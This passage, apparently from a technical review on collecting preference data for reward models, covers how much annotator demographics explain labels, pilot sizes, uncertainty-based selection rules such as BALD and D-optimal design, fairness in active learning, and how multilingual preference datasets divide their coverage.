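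The researchers also compared rating scales with five, three and two points, and five ways of handling disagreement between people who rated the same response. Finally, they compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model generates several answers and learns from how their scores compare. Each row of the table gives the gap in toxicity score between two options.

| Choice | Options compared | Gap in toxicity score |
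|---|---|---|
| Whose feedback | Women's or men's | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating or take the majority's | 0.084 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating or only unanimous items | 0.203 |

The method of handling disagreement had the largest effect, at least in the most extreme case. Part of that effect may reflect lost data, since raters disagreed on about 85% of items and keeping only the unanimous ones discards most of the dataset. The amount of data is a less convincing explanation for the weak result of majority voting, which achieved a reduction of 0.158. Averaging the ratings also leaves one label per item, yet it achieved a reduction of 0.229, almost as large as the 0.242 from keeping all the ratings. Group effects look larger by comparison on emotional awareness, where DPO beat GRPO by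 0.055, barely more than the gap between liberal and conservative feedback.

A developer that recruits a balanced set of annotators but keeps only the majority label on each item could therefore lose more than it gained from the recruiting. However, the evidence comes from ratings of single responses about gender, and nobody has shown that the same holds for comparisons of responses to general prompts.

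### How much demographics explain

Other research suggests that demographics only weakly predict how people label text. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten sets of labels for toxicity, politeness, irony and similar judgements. For each set, they fitted a regression that predicts a label from facts about the annotator, such as age, gender and sometimes political attitudes, while allowing each text its own average. These facts explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the labels. Differences between texts often explained far more, and 25% to 70% of the variance was explained by neither. For comparison, similar facts explained 72% of the variance in how Americans said they voted for president in 2012.

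Studies of single topics mostly find that annotators' demographics are only weakly related to their labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in labels of sexist tweets to the tweets themselves, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Gender and age had no significant effect. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined labels of harmful posts about US elections using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Where education and area of residence had a detectable effect, the values were about 0.07 to 0.15. The strongest association, 0.27, was between political ideology and whether a post was labeled as speculation.

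It would be a mistake to conclude from such figures that group differences are too small to matter. Suppose that B makes up a share $s$ of the annotators, that the first response wins with probability $p_A$ in group A and $p_B$ in group B, and that its overall share of the choices is $\bar p$. Group membership then explains this fraction of the variance:

$$R^2 = \frac{s(1-s)(p_A - p_B)^2}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

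When the two groups are the same size and the overall split is 50–50, the share of variance explained by group membership is the square of the gap between them. If 60% of A and 40% of B prefer the first response, the gap is 0.2 and group membership explains only 4% of the variance, well within the range that Hu and Collier found. Yet the two groups have opposite majorities, and the fitted reward will favour whichever supplies more labels. For the contested pair in the running example, where the groups split nine to one in opposite directions, the share is 53%. That is closer to the figure for presidential voting than to the figure for any of the ten labelling tasks, so the example shows a sharper division between groups than a developer should expect on most items.

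Hu and Collier's regression can also miss disagreement that changes direction from text to text, because it assumes that a given trait shifts the label by the same amount on every text. If older people prefer the blunter answer to medical questions and the gentler one to questions about grief, the two effects can cancel and the regression may find no effect of age. This matters a good deal for comparisons, because the order of the responses is arbitrary and a group has no reason to prefer the first one throughout. An average over a whole dataset also mixes the contested items with the many on which everyone agrees. The overall effect of demographics can look small even when one group differs greatly from another. In the sexism study, demographics could account for at most 8% of the variance, yet annotators from Africa had only 0.06 times the reference group's odds of calling a tweet sexist.

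*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* has a similar weakness as evidence that groups agree. In that study, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 550 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs, and collected about 23,000 choices between two courses of action. Each choice counted for or against a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. The researchers describe the groups as consistent, and their averages were generally similar. Participants chose the empathetic action 42% of the time in England, the United States and elsewhere, and men and women differed by two points. The youngest group chose it 47% of the time, against 41% or 42% in the older groups. But two groups could choose opposite actions in many of the hundreds of dilemmas and still have the same average. Most participants also lived in the United States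 or Britain, so the study provides little evidence about the rest of the world.

Some apparent group differences come from how researchers assign work to annotators. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, combined five datasets with 219,359 labels for offensive or hateful language and examined when language models give the same label as a human annotator. Earlier studies had contradicted each other about which groups the models agree with most, and the combined data show why. Models agreed less with Black annotators than with White ones in all five datasets, but no other difference between gender or ethnic groups was consistent across them.

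Alipour and colleagues found that gender, ethnicity and dataset barely predicted whether an annotator agreed with a model (a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.015, where 0 means no better than guessing the average rate). The figure rose to 0.213 when they added how much annotators disagreed about the text, how readily each annotator took offence compared with others, how closely they agreed with their own group, and the label itself. Without such adjustments, a group that happens to receive harder texts will seem to disagree with the model more. The increase comes partly from the researchers calculating the added variables from the same labels. After the adjustment, the difference between Black and White annotators grew from a coefficient of −0.071 to −0.118, which means about 11% lower odds of agreement. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) also reports a consistent pattern of misalignment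 with particular groups across four models and four datasets. Both studies measure whether annotators agree with a model, which is only indirect evidence about whether they agree with each other.

Asking annotators better questions can explain more of the variation in their answers. *iNews* (2025), a dataset of emotional reactions to news, has unusually detailed information about its annotators. The news content explained 13.1% of the variance in how strongly people reacted, and adding the personal information raised this to 28.6%. A model given each annotator's identity reached 31.7%, so a more detailed questionnaire could have added little. The result suggests that demographics explain little in other datasets partly because of what researchers chose to ask, although reactions to news may also be more personal than judgements of politeness.

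### Differences within groups

Members of a group often disagree with each other nearly as much as with outsiders. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. According to *PEARL* (2026), participants' average ratings of a model in PRISM had a standard deviation of more than 13 points out of 100, even for the model they agreed on most. Some of that spread comes from how people use a slider, since one person's 60 may be another's 75.

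Grouping people by their answers works better than grouping them by demographics. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used short written descriptions of what each rater seemed to value. These descriptions held more usable information about a person's ratings than demographics did, and clusters built from them explained more than the most predictive demographic groups.

Despite the differences between individuals, learning about each person has so far improved reward models' predictions of their choices little or not at all. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's reward into a part shared by everyone and a personal adjustment. It fits this model to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries. Removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy on new Community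 Alignment comparisons by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the adjustments gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

This null result could mean that the method can't find personal preferences. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data so that two groups of users had opposite tastes, and accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The method can therefore detect strong differences with the amount of data PRISM has, but PRISM may still contain weaker differences, or ones that the method's linear form can't express. The shared part alone predicted only 63% of choices in PRISM, which leaves many unexplained.

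Much of the remainder may be inconsistency. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. Participants' ratings and rankings of the same four conversations matched on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. Their stated wishes were steadier, with 92% agreeing that what they had written in 2023 still described what they wanted from an AI model.

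The experiment also compared ways of using the original feedback. When participants chose between opening responses, they picked a model tuned to their own past ratings 31.8% of the time, a model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5% of the time, and the untuned model 22.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on a diverse population, and comparatively little from tuning to the individual. Models given information about the user in their instructions did worst, at 17.7%, whether that information was demographics alone or a fuller summary, though they also wrote shorter answers, which people tend to rate lower. The pooled model's result is mildly reassuring for a developer deciding whom to recruit, because it suggests that a single reward model trained on varied people can serve many of them better than the starting model did, even if it can't represent their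 disagreements.

### What to record and how large a pilot must be

The demographic splits that matter vary across studies and topics. Age had the largest effect on model rankings in Petrova and colleagues' study, but in Ali and colleagues' data it affected only helpfulness. Political views mattered for election posts, and region mattered for sexism. A developer should at least record country or region, age, ethnicity and political orientation, plus first language if the data cover several languages. Gender is also easy to record, although its effects are often small and may appear only on topics like toxicity.

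A persistent pseudonymous identifier for each annotator, kept with every individual label, is more useful than any further demographic question, because without it nobody can later look for groups of annotators who make similar choices. A few sentences from each annotator about what they want from a model, which PRISM collected, are also more useful than another demographic question. Keeping all of this data puts annotators' privacy at risk, since a handful of demographic facts and some conversations may be enough to identify someone.

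A pilot can then test which splits matter for the developer's own prompts. It should give every group the same items, and choose them before any selection rule has had an influence. Otherwise differences between items will look like differences between people. The developer also has to fix what it is testing. One option is to use comparisons where the responses differ in a known way, for example where one takes a side on a political question and the other declines to. If a share $p_A$ of group A's choices and $p_B$ of group B's favour the response that takes a side, the number of labels needed from each group is about

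$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}.$$

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the two groups' rates are 55% and 45%, the bracket is 0.495 and the squared gap is 0.01, so each group must supply 389 labels.

The formula treats labels as independent, but labels from the same person are usually correlated. If each person gives $m$ labels and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the number of labels required grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten labels per person and a correlation of 0.1 (an assumed value that can be checked in the pilot), that factor is 1.9.

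| Gap between the groups | Variance explained, for equal groups | Labels per group, one per person | Labels per group, ten per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 95 | 179 |
| 55% and 45% | 1% | 389 | 739 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 0.25% | 1,566 | 2,976 |

These numbers are large compared with the running example's budget of 1,000 labels. Detecting a ten-point gap would take 778 labels even with a new person for every label. A pilot that sampled the pool at random would need about 1,214, because only 243 of those would come from B, and the 971 from A would only partly make up for the less precise estimate of B's share. Recruiting equal numbers from each group for the pilot takes fewer labels, and these can be reweighted if they later go into training. Testing many splits at once requires still more labels, since some splits will look significant by chance.

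By the same formula, samples of 100 people, like those in PRISM's seat-of-power experiment, are only large enough to reliably detect gaps of about 19 points or more. The 1,848 comparisons from Petrova and colleagues' smallest group would be enough to detect a gap of about 4.6 points on a question that every comparison helps to answer. But 28 models form 378 possible pairs, so that group supplied only about five comparisons per pair on average. A small pilot that finds no difference doesn't show that the groups agree, because with 95 labels from each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 14 points either way.

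Balancing groups of annotators has limited effect, even when the difference between the groups is well measured. Suppose that 55% of group A and 45% of group B prefer the first response. In a pool that is 80% A, 53% of the labels will favour it, and raising B's share to half lowers this by three points to 50%. Now suppose that the members of A who sign up aren't typical, and 65% of them favour the first response. The balanced dataset then has 55% in favour, which is further from the intended 50% than the 53% from an unbalanced pool of typical members. The two groups would still be equally represented in the balanced dataset, so the counts by group wouldn't reveal the problem. Quotas can't correct for who volunteers within each group, or for a selection rule that keeps choosing the same kind of member.

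## Selecting prompts by uncertainty

Most selection rules score a candidate comparison by how uncertain the reward model is about it. If every prompt in the pool already has two responses, choosing a comparison means choosing a prompt. The rules define uncertainty differently, so one may direct most of the labels to the group whose questions the model has learned least about, and another to the group whose questions people disagree about most.

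### How the rules score a prompt

The simplest rule selects the prompts for which the model's prediction is closest to 50–50. If $p$ is the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first response, the entropy of the prediction is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the model is certain. A prediction of 50% has the same entropy whether the model has seen too few similar comparisons or has seen plenty and people split evenly on them. The first case is epistemic uncertainty, which goes away with more labels, and the second is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains.

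BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, separates the two by comparing several models that all fit the labels collected so far. Developers can train these models from different starting points, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. If $M$ models predict $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with average $\bar p$, the score is

$$\text{BALD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

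This is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It estimates how much a label would help show which model is right.

| | Predictions of four models | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

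The models make fairly confident but conflicting predictions for prompt 1, so a few labels would show which ones are wrong. For prompt 2, all four models predict that people split evenly, and another label would change very little. An entropy rule gives the two prompts equal scores and keeps selecting prompt 2 no matter how many labels it already has, while BALD selects prompt 1 and drops prompt 2.

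Fisher information measures how much the labels sharpen the estimate of the reward model's parameters. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the model's last layer, which computes a reward as a weighted sum of features. Write $z_i$ for the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$. The Fisher information is then

$$\mathcal I = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^{\top}.$$

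The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90–10 split, so lopsided comparisons contribute less. The matrix $z_i z_i^{\top}$ records which features the comparison tests. D-optimal design picks the batch that makes the determinant of $\mathcal I$ as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible parameters as small as possible. If $\mathcal I$ includes the labels already collected, one more comparison multiplies the determinant by

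$$1 + p(1-p)\, z^{\top}\mathcal I^{-1}z.$$

Here $z^{\top}\mathcal I^{-1}z$ is the variance of the estimated reward difference. It shrinks as labels on similar comparisons accumulate, so the gain fades even where people remain evenly split, just as it does with BALD. Shen and colleagues explain the resemblance: when uncertainty about the parameters is roughly Gaussian, both rules reduce the same quantity. (An extended version of Fisher information can also take account of differences between annotators.)

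Near-tie selection starts from an objection to this design. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* points out that D-optimal design depends on how wide the model's confidence intervals are and ignores where they lie. Its own rule selects the comparison with the highest value of

$$D(z) - |\hat\theta^{\top}z|,$$

where $\hat\theta^{\top}z$ is the estimated reward difference and $D(z)$ is the margin of error on it. An estimate of 2 ± 1.5 scores −0.5, because it is already clear which response has the higher reward. An estimate of 0.2 ± 0.6 scores 0.4, so the rule selects it although its interval is narrower.

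Like selection by entropy, near-tie selection concentrates on questions that divide people. In the simplest case, where each label informs the model about only one question, the number of labels needed to settle a question is proportional to $1/[p(1-p)m^2]$, where $m = \log(p/(1-p))$. A 55–45 split therefore takes about 44 times as many labels as a 90–10 split, and no number of labels can settle an even split.

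These differences can have a large effect on the example pool, which is 80% A and 20% B, with 1,000 labels to buy. Suppose that all of A's questions depend on one feature and all of B's on another. Suppose also that annotators split 90–10 on A's questions and 60–40 on B's, and that the pool never runs out. The table excludes the few labels that the model needs to get started.

| Rule | Labels on A's prompts | Labels on B's prompts | Selection ratio of B |
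|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 800 | 200 | 1.00 |
| BALD or D-optimal design | 500 | 500 | 2.50 |
| Near-tie, with just enough labels to settle both questions | 83 | 917 | 4.58 |
| Entropy | 0 | 1,000 | 5.00 |

With $n$ labels on a feature, the BALD score is about $0.72/n$ bits, however evenly the labelers split. BALD therefore always selects from the group with fewer labels, and each group ends with 500. D-optimal design produces the same division because the determinant is proportional to the product of the two groups' label counts. If A's questions were more divisive than B's, BALD and D-optimal design would still give each group 500 labels, but near-tie selection would give B 83 and entropy selection would give it none.

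BALD and D-optimal design thus produce roughly the dataset a developer would want if the target were equal accuracy. Under entropy selection, B's share depends on how much its questions divide annotators, and no plausible target calls for that. Real questions share many features, so the rules would differ less in practice. The table counts only whose prompts get labels, and the annotators may belong to the other group.

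### What active selection gains

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives the best theoretical argument against picking prompts at random. It proves, by constructing an example, that random selection can leave the trained model with a large error that more labels don't reduce, as long as there are far fewer labels than prompts.

1. There are $N$ prompts and a budget of $T$ labels, with $T$ much smaller than $N$. Each prompt has a better and a worse response, and $z$ is the difference between their features.
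2. All but one of the prompts have $z = (1, 0)$. The exception, a rare prompt, has $z = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$.
3. The true parameters are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the better response leads by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt, including the rare one.
4. Random selection misses the rare prompt with probability $(1-1/N)^T$. Setting $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$ makes each annotator choose the better response with probability $1-1/N$, so most likely all $T$ labels favour it.
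5. These labels show only that the first feature is good. The best fit among parameters no larger than the true ones is $(\alpha, 0)$, which gives the better response to the rare prompt a lead of $-\alpha/2$. The model therefore picks the wrong response there and loses $\alpha/2$ in reward.

This happens with probability at least $1 - 2T/N$. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, that is 98%, and the loss is about 9.2 units of reward. Das and colleagues propose selecting the comparison with the most uncertain reward difference. Their rule would reach the rare prompt by its second query, since no label on an ordinary prompt gives information about the second feature. They also prove that the rule's worst error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, although the bound includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards.

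The loss in this proof is the loss on the worst-served prompt. The average loss over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001, so a developer has little reason to worry unless they care about people with unusual questions. The proof is a good argument for labelling unusual prompts, but it doesn't apply to people who want unusual answers, because everyone in the example shares one reward function and almost nobody chooses the worse response.

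In experiments, active selection can require much less data than random selection. Das and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of film-review text, with a sentiment classifier in place of human annotators. Active selection with 5% of the data gave a more accurate reward model than random selection with 40%. In a second experiment, on Anthropic's dialogue data, the language model trained with active selection beat the one trained with random selection 60 to 40. However, the researchers had filled more than half of that training pool with close comparisons, and they expected random selection to do badly on such a mix.

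Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model supplied all the labels. D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results, whether or not the calculation included earlier labels, and it improved further with small batches and frequent retraining.

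The near-tie experiments used the human choices in Anthropic's data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* reports that near-tie selection did best throughout. D-optimal design did well early on and then stalled, while selecting the predictions closest to 50–50 started slowly and nearly caught up with near-tie selection. Near-tie selection also did better when the reward models had to pick the best of eight responses, though its lead was smaller over D-optimal design than over some other rules, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. In theory, the gap can be much wider. For example, suppose 100 questions share no features, and the reward difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, near-tie selection needs about 200 labels to get every question right, while always picking the widest interval takes about 10,000.

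Most of these experiments trained only a small reward model on top of fixed features, which may be where such rules work best. Oh and colleagues, who trained whole language models, found no consistent gain. None of the experiments reports results by annotator group. Like most of the field, the 2025 review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* covers active selection and the diversity of preferences as separate challenges.

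### Evidence from classifiers

Researchers have studied how active learning affects different groups, but mostly with classifiers, which predict a category such as whether a person will repay a loan. Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017), in *Interpretable Active Learning*, introduced a measure called uncertainty bias. A prediction counts as certain if the model is at least as confident in it as in the median case. The uncertainty bias against group $g$ is then

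$$1 - \frac{\Pr(\text{certain} \mid \text{in } g)}{\Pr(\text{certain} \mid \text{not in } g)}.$$

If 30% of the predictions about a group are certain, compared with 60% for everyone else, the bias is 0.5. A rule that selects uncertain cases will then pick disproportionately from that group.

Phillips and colleagues applied the measure to records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The classifier, which predicted whether someone would be arrested again within two years, started with 400 random cases and then added the ones it was least certain about. Adding these cases removed most of the difference between white and Hispanic people, but after 2,000 more labels a considerable bias against Black people remained, even though they were the largest group in the data.

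The researchers repeated the process from 150 random starting pools, adding 1,500 labels each time. Pools that began with a high bias against a group tended to end with one. The starting bias explained about a quarter of the variation in the final bias for Black and for white people, and 12% for Hispanic people. An early bias can persist through a more than fourfold increase in data, though most of the variation had other causes. Because the selection rule was equivalent to choosing by entropy, we can't tell from the results whether the model lacked data on Black defendants or whether their rearrests were harder to predict.

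BALD did better in a more artificial setting. Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021), in *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, trained a network to tell images of the letter "a" from images of "d". The letters were red or blue, and the colours served as the groups. In one dataset, one colour was rare, and in the other, colour was misleadingly correlated with the letter. The table gives results on a balanced test set after labelling 10% of each dataset, with the gap between colours in percentage points.

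| Selection | Gap, rare colour | Accuracy, rare colour | Gap, misleading colour | Accuracy, misleading colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.67 | 88.5% | 10.73 | 87.2% |
| Random, equal numbers of each colour | 2.40 | 90.7% | 10.34 | 86.9% |
| BALD | 2.11 | 94.1% | 3.56 | 91.7% |

BALD had no information about the groups, yet it reduced the gap about as much as deliberate balancing when one colour was rare, and far more when colour was misleading. Balancing the colours leaves the misleading link between colour and letter in place, but BALD selects images on which models disagree, and those are the images that break the link. These results are averages of only three runs. Branchaud-Charron and colleagues also designed the data to exclude labelling errors and inherent ambiguity, both of which are common in human preferences.

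Selecting by uncertainty can also direct fewer labels to the group that needs them. In *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline one small structure in 312 synthetic brain scans. They had deformed the structure in half the scans, which made it harder to outline. Selecting scans by their average entropy gave the worst results of any selection rule and chose more of the easy scans, probably because much of the uncertainty in a whole scan is unrelated to the structure.

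Measuring entropy only around the structure reversed this. The researchers then multiplied the score by a weight that rises when the network performs poorly on a group. Compared with whole-scan entropy, the combined rule reduced the disparity between groups by 75% when the deformation was strong and 86% when it was weak. Although this rule was the fairest, random selection often gave the best raw accuracy.

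Other methods build fairness into the selection rule from the start. Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2020), in *Fair Active Learning*, select the item with the highest value of

$$\alpha H + (1-\alpha)\big(F_{\text{now}} - \mathbb E[F_{\text{next}}]\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction, $F$ measures the unfairness of the classifier, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Since nobody knows the item's label yet, the rule retrains the classifier once for each possible label and averages the resulting unfairness, weighting each outcome by its predicted probability. In their experiments, $F$ was the difference between groups in how often the classifier gave the favourable answer.

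A simpler approach is to take the next item from the group on which the model currently performs worst. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, prove that for simple models such as logistic regression, this approaches the lowest achievable error for the worst-off group. The remaining gap is the sum of a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ and an error from measuring each group's performance on a finite sample. They also point out that if one group is harder to predict than the others under any model, the rule will take every item from that group, so they propose drawing some of the items from the whole population.

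Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes*, object that earlier methods need thousands of labels before they start, between 2,000 and 15,000 on one standard dataset. Their method draws some items from cases on which plausible classifiers disagree. It draws others in equal numbers from each group, because the data on the smaller group limits how accurately the gap between groups can be estimated. The benefits appeared after about 100 labels.

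All three methods require the group membership of every candidate item, which developers often don't record. In *Fairness Without Harm*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) require it only for a small validation set. They guess each candidate's label and estimate whether training on that candidate would narrow the gap between groups in the validation set without reducing accuracy. As with the influence scores of Min and colleagues, the result depends on whose labels the validation set contains.

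All of these methods can fail when the labels are biased. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested five selection rules, including those of Anahideh and colleagues and Abernethy and colleagues. One experiment used census records in which about a third of the men but only a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000. The researchers imagined a developer using income as a stand-in for what people's skills deserve. They created a second set of labels, which they treated as the truth, by moving randomly chosen women into the high-income class until the rates for men and women matched. They trained the classifier only on the original labels.

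The classifier was more accurate for women than for men when measured against the original labels, and the gap narrowed as Anahideh and colleagues' rule collected more data. When measured against the adjusted labels, it was less accurate for women, and the gap widened. A rule that used the original labels to prioritize the worse-served group would therefore have prioritized men.

A second experiment used 1,471 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive language. For each tweet, the classifier received the label of whichever worker was most biased against African American English. Under entropy-based selection, the measured gap in accuracy between dialects approached zero while the true gap grew. Li and colleagues chose these labels as a worst case, so the experiment does not show how often this happens.

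### When the labels conflict

These studies all assume that each item has a correct label, even if annotators sometimes get it wrong. If the labels are right, more data on B's items helps B no matter who the annotators are. With preferences, the choice of annotators matters a great deal, because members of A and B may answer the same prompt differently without either being mistaken.

Suppose a rule such as BALD correctly identifies that the reward model is uncertain about B's prompts for lack of data, and so selects them for many labels. Everyone agrees on 60% of these prompts. On the other 40%, as with the earlier contested pair, A prefers the first response and B the second, each by nine to one, so the preference the reward model learns there depends on who does the labelling.

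| Who labels B's prompts | Choices for the first response on contested prompts | Its lead in fitted reward | B's prompts on which B's usual choice gets the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of B | 10% | −2.20 | 100% |
| A pool that is 80% A | 74% | 1.05 | 60% |
| Members of A | 90% | 2.20 | 60% |

Collecting more labels from the mixed pool makes B's usual choice less likely to win on the contested prompts. With five labels on such a prompt, it wins a majority about 11% of the time by chance. With 25 labels, this falls to 0.5%. Selection has raised the share of B's prompts in the data, but the reward model has learned A's answers to them.

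Measuring accuracy separately for each group's prompts would not reveal the problem. If the validation labels come from the same mixed pool, the model's ranking matches the majority of labels on every one of B's prompts, so a worst-group rule would stop prioritizing B. Li and colleagues also saw the measured gap close while the real gap grew, but they could attribute this to biased labels.

Measuring error separately for each annotator group exposes the problem but can't remove the conflict. The usual measure is log loss, which measures, in bits, how unexpected the annotators' choices are on average given the model's predictions. When the model predicts 74% for the first response, the loss on a contested prompt is 0.59 bits for A and 1.79 for B. Under the rule of Abernethy and colleagues, the next labels would come from members of B until the prediction reached 50%, where both groups have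 a loss of 1 bit. This would improve predictions for B but worsen them for A, and the model would rate the two responses equally even though most people have a clear preference between them. That may be a fair compromise, but choosing it is a decision about whose preferences count. In the classifier studies, by contrast, extra data on one group can often improve predictions for it without making them much worse for the others.

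The weakness that Abernethy and colleagues describe is also more serious for preferences. If a group's members split evenly on every question, the model's loss on that group can't fall below 1 bit, however well it fits. A worst-group rule could spend the entire budget on a group because its members disagree with one another.

The classifier evidence applies less to groups whose prompts are more often contested. Nearly all PRISM participants wanted factual and fluent answers. If someone uses a dialect that the model handles badly to ask how to repair a bicycle, annotators from either group would probably choose the same response, provided they understand the question. Extra labels on such prompts should help the group that writes them, as they did in the classifier studies. If someone asks how strictly to observe a religious rule, extra labels from people outside the group mostly teach the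 model those people's views.

Uncertainty scores don't show which kind of prompt is being scored. Suppose a vendor has recruited only members of A, and 50 of them have labelled one of the contested prompts. Models trained on their choices will all predict about a 90% chance that the first response is preferred. The prompt's BALD score will be only about 0.014 bits, even though labels from B could reverse that prediction. The score is so low because all the models share the Bradley-Terry assumption that it doesn't matter who answers.

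## Dividing the budget between languages and countries

Developers can identify a prompt's language even in datasets that have no information about the annotators, so they can set each language's share of the budget themselves instead of letting an uncertainty score determine it. The right shares depend on what existing data covers, how accurate reward models are in each language, and whether labels in one language improve predictions for people who speak another.

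### Who answered, and in which language

Much public preference data comes from arenas, websites where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 votes cast on one such site from April to July 2025. The prompts are in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half are in English.

Other projects choose their languages or countries in advance. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) paid fluent speakers to compare responses in 13 languages besides English. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had native speakers rate answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn survey answers from 20 countries into comparisons.

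| Dataset | Size and languages | Who judged the responses | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena release | About 140,000 votes in over 100 languages | Visitors to the site | The same visitors |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages | Three to five paid fluent speakers per comparison | ChatGPT users who had shared their conversations |
| CARE | 3,490 questions and 31,700 responses in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese | Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers | Mostly native speakers; a few prompts are translations from English |
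| PLURAL | About 500,000 comparisons for 20 countries, all in English | Nobody; models inferred preferences from 2,000 people's survey answers | Language models |

In HelpSteer3, each language's share closely follows its share of an older collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, which ends in April 2023, so each selection ratio is close to 1. Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual part, Korean 10.4%, French and Spanish 10.1% each, and Indonesian 2.1%, or about 170 comparisons. Korean has about five times as many comparisons as Indonesian, though Indonesia has more than five times South Korea's population. This imbalance comes from who used ChatGPT early and shared their conversations. Arabic, Hindi and every African language are missing.

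Being fluent in a language is also different from living where it is spoken. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to justify each choice in English, which excludes anyone who speaks only Korean or only Vietnamese. They also dropped comparisons that annotators strongly disagreed on. Guo and colleagues recruited international students to write new questions about social norms, because people who have moved abroad notice customs that others take for granted. This is a sensible way to find such questions, but students abroad are an unusual sample of any country's population.

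Text by native speakers may contain little about their culture. Guo and colleagues searched an existing collection of native-written questions and answers and judged 27% of the Chinese examples culturally relevant, compared with 18% of the Japanese and 3% of the Arabic. Many of the rest were questions like how many hearts an octopus has. A developer could therefore buy thousands of Arabic labels and learn little about what Arabic speakers want on questions where culture matters.

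PLURAL avoids the recruitment problem by starting from surveys with nationally representative samples. A language model receives each respondent's demographic profile and answers to a group of related questions, such as how important family, work and leisure are. It writes a dilemma that a user might bring to an assistant, along with one response that fits the answers and one that conflicts with them. A second step expands both responses to a natural length.

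This process preserves much of the difference between countries. A classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4% of the time using the survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the generated comparisons, compared with 20% for guessing. But the respondents never saw the dilemmas, so they might not have made the choices generated for them. For example, someone who tells an interviewer that obedience matters in children may still prefer the gentler answer about their own child.

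There is some evidence that the language mix of a dataset changes which models win. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) analysed 17,480 Arena comparisons between 15 models and found three different winners across five language groups. Splitting the comparisons also by whether the prompt tested instruction following produced four winners across six groups. However, 15 models form 105 pairs. If half of the comparisons are in English, all the other languages together supply only about 83 per pair, so a few votes may decide the winner in any one of those languages. Speakers of different languages may also use models for different tasks, with some doing more coding, and the winners varied by task as well.

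### How accurate reward models are outside English

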